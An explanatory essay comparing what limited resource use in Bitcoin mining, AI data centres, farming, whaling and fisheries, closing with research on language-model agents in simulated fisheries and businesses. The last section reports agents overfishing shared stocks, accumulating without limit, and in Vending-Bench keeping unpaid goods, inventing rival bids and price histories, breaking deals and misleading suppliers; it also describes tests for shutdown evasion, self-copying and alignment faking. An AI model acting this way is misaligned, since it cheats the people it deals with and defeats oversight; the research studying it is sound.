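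Foreign inspectors eventually boarded the whaling ships, but no outside body had authority over the Aral's rivers, and diversion continued until little water was left. Soviet planners hoped to get round this physical limit by bringing water from Siberian rivers, but the scheme ended with the Soviet Union in 1991. Demand for irrigation continued after the collapse, and Uzbekistan kept its own state cotton quotas until 2020. Micklin and Aladin wrote in 2008 that four of the five new Central Asian states intended to expand irrigation, mainly to feed growing populations, and that Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan wanted to keep growing cotton for the foreign currency it earned. They estimated that modernising the canals would save 12 cubic kilometres of water a year but cost at least $16 billion, and the governments lacked both the money and the political will.

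## Bitcoin mining and AI data centres

Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, runs on software that fixes in advance how many new coins appear each day. Nobody can raise that number the way Soviet planners could raise a target whenever a fleet met it. The "miners" who compete for the coins fill warehouses with computers and use about 0.7 percent of the world's electricity. AI data centres are growing fast too, but the reward their owners are competing for has no fixed size.

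### How the software fixes output

Miners, rather than a bank, record Bitcoin transactions in a shared ledger, adding them in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that, when combined with the block's data and scrambled by a standard formula, gives a result below a set threshold. The only known way to find one is to guess, so mining machines make trillions of guesses a second. The first miner to succeed adds the block and receives new coins.

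When miners install more machines, someone finds a valid number sooner. The software corrects for this with a difficulty adjustment every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks to mine. If those blocks took only one week, the software makes the puzzle twice as hard, and the average time per block returns to ten minutes. The reward also halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It started at 50 coins a block and has been 3.125 since April 2024. At 144 blocks a day, miners receive a total of 450 new coins, however many machines they run.

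A miner who adds machines therefore gets more coins only by taking them from other miners. Newcomers have a reason to join until the profit is gone, as in an unregulated fishery, but in mining they don't change total output.

### The most electricity the reward can buy

At an illustrative price of $100,000 a coin, the 450 coins mined each day are worth $45 million. If electricity costs $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, that buys 900 million kilowatt-hours, or 900 gigawatt-hours. If miners together used more than that, they would spend more on power than they earned. Even a miner who expects the price to rise has no reason to accept such a loss, since buying coins would be cheaper than mining them.

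| New coins a day | Price of a coin | Electricity per kWh | Most electricity the reward can buy in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | $100,000 | $0.05 | 900 GWh |
| 450 | $50,000 | $0.05 | 450 GWh |
| 450 | $100,000 | $0.10 | 450 GWh |
| 450 | $100,000 | $0.025 | 1,800 GWh |
| 225 (after the next halving) | $100,000 | $0.05 | 450 GWh |

People who send bitcoins pay transaction fees to the miners, which raise the cap, usually by a few percent at most. Miners also have to pay for machines, buildings and staff out of the reward, which lowers the cap by much more. The cap depends on miners having to pay for power, so the reward hardly limits how much they use where electricity is stolen or nearly free.

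More efficient chips do not lower the cap. Suppose 100 identical miners each spend $450,000 a day on power and each earn 1 percent of the $45 million. One of them installs chips that make twice as many guesses per kilowatt-hour. It then makes 2 of every 101 guesses and earns about $891,000 with the same power bill. The others have to install the same chips to keep up, the difficulty doubles, and each miner again earns $450,000 and spends $450,000. Maize growers went through the same cycle with hybrid seed, except that grain buyers ended up with more maize. Spending on power falls only if the new machines cost more and so take a larger share of the reward.

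Recent figures fit this account. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, Bitcoin mining hardware became 24 percent more efficient in the year to June 2024, yet the miners' electricity use grew by 17 percent, to 138 terawatt-hours a year, so the number of guesses must have risen by roughly half.

### How close miners come to the cap

Nobody can meter the whole network, because anyone can join it from anywhere. The best-known running estimate is a Cambridge index, but it can't show whether the cap holds because, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, it assumes that miners use only profitable hardware. The centre's survey of mining companies is better evidence. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports the survey's preliminary results, which cover firms with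 a little more than half of the network's computing power. They imply that miners were using electricity at a rate of 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, up 38 percent in 18 months.

That is about 520 gigawatt-hours a day, or 58 percent of the illustrative cap. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $26 million. Electricity makes up over 80 percent of miners' cash costs, so their total cash costs would be at most $32.5 million, leaving at least $12.5 million of the $45 million for machines and profit. The price of a coin also rose by roughly a third over those 18 months, so power use grew about as fast as the reward. Two dates are weak evidence, though, and the price swung widely between them.

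The next halving is due in 2028. If the coin price were $100,000 and power still cost $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the reward would buy 450 gigawatt-hours a day, less than miners used in December 2025. They would have to cut back unless fees rose or they found cheaper power. If the coin price doubles by then, it will offset the halving. The code limits the number of coins, but the amount of electricity miners can profitably use also depends on the price buyers pay for them.

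### What China's ban did

In the spring of 2021, China had about half of the world's Bitcoin mining. The government announced a crackdown in May, and provinces shut miners down over the following weeks. By mid-July Bitcoin's software had lowered the mining difficulty by about 45 percent, so a machine outside China earned roughly 80 percent more coins for the same electricity, which gave miners there an incentive to replace the capacity China had lost.

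Miners shipped their machines abroad, mainly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia, and some kept mining secretly in China. The network's computing power had recovered by the end of the year. Estimated electricity use was 89 terawatt-hours in 2021 and 95.5 in 2022, so the ban moved the industry but shrank it only briefly. Soy farmers in the Amazon had much less reason to move their clearing elsewhere, because nearly all buyers there refused soy from newly cleared land at the same time.

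The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* found that the United States has since strengthened its position as the largest mining country, though American firms were more willing to answer the survey. Miners keep looking for cheap power elsewhere. Some set up in Ethiopia after it built a huge dam on the Nile and had hydropower to sell.

### Miners who sell their power to AI

A Bitcoin miner with a large grid connection can now also use it for AI computing. About 10 percent of the miners in the latest Cambridge survey had already allocated some of their power to AI or similar computing. Of the rest, more than 40 percent said they were definitely exploring it, and 10 percent said they definitely were not. Alexander Neumueller, who presented the results, warned that miners who intend to look into it have not committed to deploying it.

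Converting a mining site to an AI data centre is expensive. Mining machines can sit in basic buildings and shut down when electricity prices rise, while AI servers need better cooling, faster networks and a reliable power supply. But because miners could convert, they already face an opportunity cost. If AI firms will pay the equivalent of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour for a site where power costs $0.05, a miner who keeps mining gives up the difference. Electricity then effectively costs the miner $0.10, so the same mining reward justifies using only half as much. Competition for power from a richer industry could therefore shrink Bitcoin mining, which China's ban did not do, though so far few miners have converted.

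### Why AI companies keep building

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about two and a half times as much as Bitcoin mining and 1.7 percent of the world total. The figure comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Data centres also run websites, video and office software, but AI is growing fastest. Electricity use in 2025 grew by 50 percent at AI-focused centres and by 17 percent across all data centres, while the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts growth in world electricity use at 3 percent.

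The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand, and AI-focused use to triple. Total use would grow by about 14 percent a year, slightly slower than in 2025. The agency thinks growth could be faster after 2030.

Efficiency gains have been far larger in AI than in mining. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of data centres' consumption. But people have taken up video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents that carry out long tasks, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. When chips improve, Bitcoin's fixed reward keeps miners' spending on power constant. But AI companies can earn more by selling new services, so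 better chips may lead them to spend more on power.

The capital spending of the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas.

The price of electricity does little to restrain AI data centres. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, all the power that data centres used in 2025 would have cost about $24 billion. Doubling the price would ruin many Bitcoin miners, but it would add only another $24 billion to the data centres' bill, which is small compared with $400 billion of investment.

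Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an example of how far ahead AI firms commit to spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the November 2026 update to the company's filing for a stock-market listing. The $895.4 billion covers future purchases and leases. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, so some of the money may never be due.

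A further amendment on 10 November raised Anthropic's compute commitments to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Half is due before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the latest level would total $68 billion, so the company needs to keep growing just to cover those payments.

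Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained why a company would take such a risk. It must arrange computing capacity years ahead, while its future revenue is still uncertain. It may lose customers to competitors if it arranges too little, or be unable to pay if it arranges too much. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible.

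AI companies thus have a profit target, which gives them a reason to stop expanding when more capacity would no longer add profit. But they have to judge when that will happen from forecasts, and every company that fears losing customers has a reason to believe high ones. If the forecasts prove too high, construction should slow, but the existing centres would probably keep running, much as maize farmers keep planting at a loss.

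### What limits data centres now

The agency says data centre growth is limited by shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment, chips and capital, and by opposition from residents. World electricity supply is not the limit, since it is nowhere near exhausted. Investment has jumped, but the agency has kept its central forecast close to the one from 2025 because these shortages make faster growth unlikely in the next few years.

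Developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which is the clearest sign that connections are limiting expansion. In the United States, some are building their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Most developers would rather connect to the grid, but the agency estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could be powering data centres by 2030. Only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building, and gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70 percent in 2025.

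The supply of chips limits AI data centres wherever they are built. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA expects the current shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Until then, quicker grid connections might mainly change where the available chips go. Plans for new sites are therefore a poor guide to future power use. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's present peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these data centres will surely never be built.

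Finance could be the first limit to slow expansion. Data centres now cost more than technology companies can fund from their own money, so building them depends on lenders and shareholders believing in future revenue. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) inferred from quarterly totals that Anthropic's revenue barely grew between July and September. He also noted that firms that rent out computing power had borrowed tens of billions of dollars expecting very fast growth, and that interest rates were rising sharply. His monthly figures are estimates, but the quarterly totals show revenue growth slowing from 141 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third.

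### Votes against data centres

Residents can also refuse data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about them in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that 40 of the 41 votes went against data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

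| Result | Type of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 |
| Approved | Partial ban, such as on large centres only | 12 |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved | Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved | Non-binding opposition | 2 |
| Defeated | Rezoning or permission for particular sites | 5 |
| Defeated | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
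| Defeated | Non-binding support | 7 |

These votes can stop a particular project. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four areas of residential land, which keeps data centres off those sites for now. But nine of the 40 results have no legal force, the moratoriums expire within months, and developers can still win the vote where projects need voter approval. Even a full ban applies only within one community, and the country has more than 19,000 municipalities. A developer can try another town with land and a grid connection.

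Local bans could limit the national total if they spread through the places with good connections. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 40 results, so developers there may soon have far fewer sites to choose from. There is little sign yet of a national effect. Alongside its *IEA Report*, Industrial Info Resources published a count of $160 billion in American data-centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026, though planned starts often slip. There is opposition outside America too. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports protests in February over water use in Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest clusters of data centres.

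Developers may be able to win over some opponents by paying more of the costs that data centres create. Electricity costs were among the voters' main concerns, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. The IEA argues that data centres need not raise other customers' bills if regulators make the centres pay their share of new power stations and grid upgrades. Perry, Ohio, voted for a milder version, which requires large data centres that want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found that objections to pollution and the loss of land were also behind the votes, and such terms would do less to address those.

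## What stopped each system

Prices, laws and shortages stopped these production systems at very different points, and some are still growing.

| System | Target | Main resource taken | Where growth slowed or stopped | Binding check | When the check loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World farming | Mostly profit | Land | Roughly flat since 2001, at over a third of all land | Limited demand for food | Fuel and oil crops spread onto new land |
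| American maize | Profit | Land, nitrogen | Below its 1932 area | Grain price | Ethanol raised the area |
| Broiler chickens | Profit, through faster growth | Feed | Growth per bird levelling off since about 2000; numbers still rising | Biology for each bird, demand for the flock | No clear test |
| American dairy cows | Milk yield, later profit | Feed, land | Herd shrank 64% from 1944 to 2007 | Limited demand for milk | No clear test |
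| Indonesian oil palm | Profit | Forest and other land | New planting fell 80% from 2012 to 2019 | Price, then rules, pledges and costs | Price recovered, but forest clearing stayed low |
| Amazon soy | Profit | Forest | Direct clearing fell to nearly zero after 2006; soy area kept growing | Traders' refusal to buy | Agreement collapsed by early 2026; no surge so far |
| Northern cod | Profit, under lax quotas | Fish | Stock had collapsed by 1992 | Depletion, then a moratorium | Quota rose 55% in 2026; too early to judge |
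| High Plains irrigation | Profit, sometimes yield | Groundwater | 9% of the aquifer gone by 2019, far more in places | Return on each unit of water; a cap in one area | Better nozzles raised pumping |
| Commercial whaling | Profit | Whales | Some fleets left in the 1960s, after stocks had collapsed | Cost of finding whales, then a moratorium | Engines and factory ships raised catches |
| Soviet whaling | Total | Whales | Large-scale illegal hunt ended about 1972, legal hunt in 1987 | Foreign observers, then scarcity, cost and the moratorium | No clear test |
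| Soviet cotton | Close to total | River water | About 96% of the flow or more by the mid-1980s | The rivers' supply | Planned water from Siberia never came |
| Bitcoin mining | Profit | Electricity | Still growing, at about 0.7% of world use | Value of the reward | Power use rose with the coin price |
| AI data centres | Profit | Electricity, chips | Still growing, at 1.7% of world electricity in 2025 | Grid connections, chips, finance | Some developers are building gas plants |

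Five of the thirteen systems grew once the check on them loosened: world farming, American maize, High Plains irrigation, commercial whaling and Bitcoin. For most of the others, the evidence about what stopped them is mainly timing.

### Limited demand and cheap land

Farmers who sell food to people with enough to eat have mostly met extra demand by producing more per hectare. *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land* (Villoria 2026) estimates that a 1 percent rise in world farm productivity, measured as output relative to all inputs, reduces world cropland by 0.34 percent.

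Higher farm productivity in a single country usually leaves its cropland unchanged or expands it. Of the 70 countries in his sample, Villoria estimated that higher productivity reduced domestic cropland only in India, China, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey and Bangladesh. Doubling Canada's productivity would expand Canadian cropland by about 30 percent, because its farmers sell into a world market.

A large market leads to land clearing only where cheap land is available. Many Brazilian farmers have begun to harvest a second crop each year, often maize after soy. Jeddi and DePaula, whom Villoria cites, attribute 5.5 million hectares of new cropland at Brazil's farming frontier, or 44 percent of the total there, to this change. They found no significant effect in long-settled farming areas. Clearing also depends on access to the market. In India, Asher and colleagues found that small rural roads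 left forest cover unchanged, while better highways to larger markets led to forest loss nearby.

The plateau in farmland also depends on productivity continuing to rise. Productivity grew by 2.00 percent a year in 2001–2010 but by only 0.45 percent a year in 2021–2023. At Villoria's ratio, that slowdown cuts the yearly saving from 0.68 to 0.15 percent of cropland. On 1.6 billion hectares, the difference is about 8 million hectares a year, more than twice the rate at which cropland has grown since 2001. Three years are too few to establish a trend, but farmland could start to expand again if the slowdown lasts.

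### Free resources and output quotas

Limited demand did much less to protect resources that were free to take. Cod crews, irrigators and whalers continued until cost, law or depletion stopped them. How much of the resource was left by then depended largely on how fast costs rose as it ran down. High Plains farmers could pump water from greater depths at little cost, and because cod gather in shoals, they stayed easy to catch almost until the stock collapsed.

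Soviet output quotas had the most extreme results. Cotton growing took nearly all the water of two rivers, and whalers hunted protected species for decades while discarding much of what they killed. The whaling fleets did not have to earn a profit, so falling catches did not drive them out as quickly as they would have driven out commercial fleets. But both cases come from one country, whose government also overrode its scientists' warnings and hid its catches, so setting targets for output rather than profit may not account for all the damage. Northern cod also collapsed, although the crews who caught it sold at market prices.

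### Less land, more nitrogen and water

A system that stops using more of one resource may be using more of another. Since the 1960s, fertiliser use has grown far faster than farmland, and Krausmann and colleagues cite a fivefold rise in water withdrawals for farming over the last century. Villoria attributes two-thirds of the growth in world farm output in 2021–2023 to using more inputs per hectare.

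The American fuel mandate had a similar effect. Lark and colleagues estimate that its 2007 expansion increased synthetic nitrogen use by 7.5 percent, about three times the percentage increase in cropland. Two-thirds of the extra nitrogen went onto existing fields where farmers planted maize more often, so total cropland figures would not reflect it.

Even the share of plant growth that people take can hide a shift of this kind. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 19 percent of potential growth in 2020. Krausmann and colleagues' figure for 2005 was 25 percent, but the methods differ, so the gap is not evidence of a fall. On Asian cropland, natural vegetation would produce 2.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Crops there produce about 4.0 billion, and farmers take 3.0 billion of it, more than natural vegetation would have produced.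 The 1.0 billion left is 1.8 billion less than natural growth, so the measure puts the share taken at 63 percent, the lowest for cropland in any region. Growth above the natural level usually requires heavy use of irrigation, fertiliser or pesticides, which the measure doesn't count.

Soy farming in the Amazon shifted from forest to land farmers had already cleared, which did less harm than clearing more forest would have. Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Soy industry giants leave zero-deforestation pact* cites a WWF Brazil figure that only 2.1 percent of deforestation in monitored municipalities since 2008 was directly linked to soy.

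Some systems reduced their use of most resources at the same time. American dairy farming used less feed and less land in total while producing more milk. In north-west Europe, farming's combined use of land, labour, capital and materials fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2016 without a drop in output. Villoria attributes the reduction to reforms of EU farm policy. In the United States and Canada, where total inputs stayed almost constant, rising productivity led to larger harvests. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system uses fewer resources or produces more.

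### Whaling for profit and subsidised maize

Limited demand for lamp oil in the nineteenth century did not protect whales for long, because whale oil had other uses. Messinger and Trembath argue in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that coal gas, lard oil and later kerosene took over the lighting market. By the 1860s, the sperm whale catch had been falling for two decades. But engines, better harpoons and processing at sea later made distant whales worth hunting, and manufacturers used the oil in lubricants and margarine. The catch eventually peaked at three times its earlier high.

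Messinger and Trembath credit substitutes with ending the second hunt as well. At a meeting in 1971, a year before the United States passed a law protecting marine mammals, a lubricant specialist reported that replacements matched sperm oil on price and performance. According to Resilience, the sociologist Richard York argued that petroleum did not save the whales. He and Messinger and Trembath disagree less than this suggests, because they accept that oil made the larger twentieth-century hunt possible. Their evidence that substitutes ended that hunt is weak. Others at the 1971 meeting thought that relatively few replacements had all of sperm oil's qualities. Substitutes also don't explain why large-scale illegal Soviet whaling ended when foreign observers came aboard.

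Commercial whaling had done great damage before the Soviet fleets arrived, which makes it harder to put most of the blame on output quotas. Neither commercial nor Soviet whalers had to pay for the whales they killed, and that probably mattered more than whether they worked for a private company or to meet a state quota.

American maize is a difficult case for a different reason, because its area has been growing. AgriNews' *USDA boosts corn harvest from mid-year projection* (2026) reports that the area harvested in 2025 was the largest since 1933. The longer record still shows no sign of runaway growth. By USDA's count, farmers planted 14 percent fewer acres in 2026 than the 113 million they planted in 1932.

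Policy first reduced the maize area by paying farmers to leave land idle, and later increased it through the fuel mandate. Villoria points out that under such a mandate, cheaper maize does not increase demand for maize to make fuel unless oil is expensive enough to make ethanol beyond the required amount worthwhile.

Producers and their political allies also worked to loosen the checks on several of these industries. Maize growers lobbied for wider ethanol sales, Dutch delegates delayed whaling quotas, and Brazilian soy states withdrew tax incentives from traders who had agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared forest. The soy agreement had lasted nearly 20 years, so even a long-standing check may not survive. A preliminary study by Brazil's Amazon Environmental Research Institute, cited by DW, found that ending the agreement could increase Amazon deforestation by up to 30 percent by 2045.

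### How far thirteen cases can be trusted

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and some of them overlap. Chickens eat maize, maize is part of world farming, and Soviet and commercial fleets hunted the same whales. Even thirteen independent cases picked at random would leave a lot of doubt. If 21 percent of all such systems expanded without limit, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that a sample of thirteen included none of them (0.79 to the power of 13).

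These cases are not a random sample, because they are the ones with good records. Governments often tax, subsidise or regulate the industries that have long annual statistics, so the sample probably favours systems that were already under some control. Much of the Soviet whale catch might have stayed secret if one biologist had not secretly kept the forms that recorded it. Other producers may have exhausted a resource without leaving any figures.

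Checks also act together, as price, permits and pledges did in Indonesia, so it is hard to tell how strong each one is. If one check loosens and the system doesn't grow, another may be limiting it, and the first could still limit it if the second disappeared.

Whether any of these systems expanded without limit depends partly on the area considered. None took the whole world supply of a resource, and most stopped far short of it, but Soviet cotton farming came very close to taking all the water in its own river basin.

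None of the thirteen systems could overpower the society around it. Farmers, miners and whaling companies needed customers, lenders and workers, and governments could fine them or shut them down. The Soviet ministries had the most power, since they belonged to the state that was supposed to regulate them.

None of these systems expanded without limit worldwide, but that does not show that a single target is safe. Most of the restraint came from buyers, laws, biology or a shortage of the resource, and little of it came from the target itself. A system can also do lasting harm long before it takes everything. Soviet whalers did lasting harm to the right whales of the North Pacific, although these whales made up only about 0.1 percent of their catch.

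## AI agents given one goal in simulated businesses and fisheries

Since 2024, researchers have put language models into small simulated fisheries and businesses and recorded how much the models took and from whom. A language model needs no rest or wages, so in that respect it is closer to the paperclip machine than a fishing crew is, but it has almost no power in these tests.

### Five agents and a lake

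Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of a language model share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and to factories that pollute a river.

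Fishing is free in this game, so the agents don't face the cost that eventually stops an open-access fleet. They still catch more over the year if they limit their fishing. If they catch a total of 50 tonnes each month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so each agent can take 10 tonnes a month, or 120 over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20. The lake can still recover from a first catch of 70 tonnes, because the remaining 30 grow to 60 and a catch of only 10 would then let it refill. But if the agents take 50 tonnes in the second month, they start the third with 20.

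Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid nudging the agents towards greed or cooperation. They ran each model five times in each of the three versions.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average take per agent (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36 |
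| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Smaller models | 0 | under 2 | 20 to 24 |

No model sustained the resource in every run. Several of the smaller models had an average take of 20, which means they used up the whole resource in the first month. Their capture was unbounded, but it is poor evidence that they wanted as many fish as possible, since an agent with that goal could have caught six times as many. Some of the overfishing might have been rational if each agent expected the others to overfish too, because they could not talk until after the first catch. Piatti and colleagues mainly blame weak forecasting. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents kept the resource going for longer, with a correlation of 0.83.

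A replication supports the forecasting explanation, though ambiguously. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishing version a few times per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year in every run, while GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, GPT-4o mini lasted 12 months and made the largest possible catch. Both research teams describe the added sentence as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did this?" kind. But it also gives the agents the sustainable catch, so it may have worked because they no longer had to calculate that figure.

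Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because most of the models that failed at the fishing task succeeded at another with the same underlying mathematics. In this version, written by Curvo and colleagues, housemates have to clear away trash before it makes their home unlivable. Llama-3-8B lasted two months in the fishing simulation and all 12 in the house. Clearing trash took each agent time and resources, so a selfish agent would have left it to the others, but most of the models did their share and some discussed a rota. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up human habits of sharing chores.

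Adding a deliberately greedy agent did make the outcome worse. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average take nearly halved. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. They had no other way to restrain it, since the game did not let them fine or exclude anyone.

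In the replication, one GPT-4o mini agent fishing with four DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 20 tonnes in the first month but agreed to 10 after a discussion, and the lake survived. When two of the five agents were GPT-4o mini, only a third of runs lasted the year. When one GPT-4o mini agent fished with four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake collapsed after about four months on average.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. The better 2024 models already managed the lake successfully when they shared it with copies of themselves, so current models would probably find that easy. Their planning skill would not determine how they would treat a greedy partner or respond to instructions to be greedy themselves.

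### When enough is enough

GovSim agents do better the more they catch, provided they leave enough to grow back. With other targets, such as room temperature or blood sugar, more is worse beyond a certain point. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could respect such a limit over 100 steps.

Both models could usually hold one quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often did well for dozens of steps and then began to accumulate one of them. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini had a target of 100 for each quantity. Starting at step 31, it added 15 units of the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. It finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

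In another task, the agent divided 10 units per step between two goods, each worth less per unit as it accumulated. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put everything into the first good and ended with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. As an illustration, if each good's value were the square root of its total, this result would score 45.2, while an even split would score 49.6. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance reduced such failures but did not end them.

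Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models' failures resembled those of a runaway optimiser, so the models were not merely confused. But a good optimiser would have split the goods evenly, because that scores higher. The models had stopped pursuing the goal in their instructions, and it is unclear what replaced it. One possible explanation is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its own recent answers, and the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 looks very much like such a pattern. Besides self-imitation, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models fall back on "more is better" when uncertain, or that training on simple sums of rewards favours extreme choices.

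The design of the two-quantity task also made excess more likely than shortage. An agent could add to a quantity but not subtract from it, and when random changes pushed the level too high, it could only wait. A careless habit of continuing to add would therefore look like maximising. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish examples instead of overall failure rates, so it is hard to judge how typical the worst runs were. Still, a real agent that slips into repeating itself could waste a great deal of material even if it isn't trying to maximise anything.

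### What training for reward does

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward, so it is a plausible source of maximising behaviour. He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval to test whether this training makes language models more inclined to use the means that instrumental convergence predicts. Its 76 tasks cover shutdown evasion, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception.

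*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the test to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the tendency being tested.

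| Stage of training | Tasks showing the tendency (of 76) |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 |
| After learning from pairs | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 |
| Final model | 9 |

Reinforcement learning thus coincided with a rise and then a larger fall. A version of the model with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion also went from 27 tasks at the start to 17 at the end. The peak is the least certain part of the result, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 percent for the final model.

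The decline might also be a result of the fixed length at which Alparslan and colleagues cut answers off. If the model learned to reason for longer, fewer of its later answers would have reached a plan that a judge could object to. More importantly for resource capture, none of the six categories is about money, land or materials. Hacking and self-copying would take computing power, but the test records only what a model writes about them. A reward for correct mathematics may also have quite different effects from a reward for profit.

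### Vending machines run for profit

Business simulations show more clearly what an agent does when it can gain at someone's expense. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine to test whether they could stay coherent over a long job made up of easy tasks. The models' performance often deteriorated over time. Backlund and Petersson also noted that the skills involved, acquiring capital and managing resources, could be used for harm.

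The current version, *Vending-Bench 2* from the testing company Andon Labs, scores a model on its bank balance after one simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and handles stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. In a related game, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

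The bank balance is a profit target, because spending on stock and fees reduces it. Harm to a supplier or customer reduces it only if the simulation makes the agent pay for that harm. The table gives average balances from solo runs. It also lists conduct that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describe, some of it from games against rivals.

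| Model | Average final balance | Conduct towards others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, broke deals with competitors, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |

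GPT-6 Sol kept goods without paying, as Omohundro's chess robot would if that helped it win. Unlike GPT-4o when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer, these agents could act, and they cheated. The stakes were also far lower, and human buyers bluff about rival bids too.

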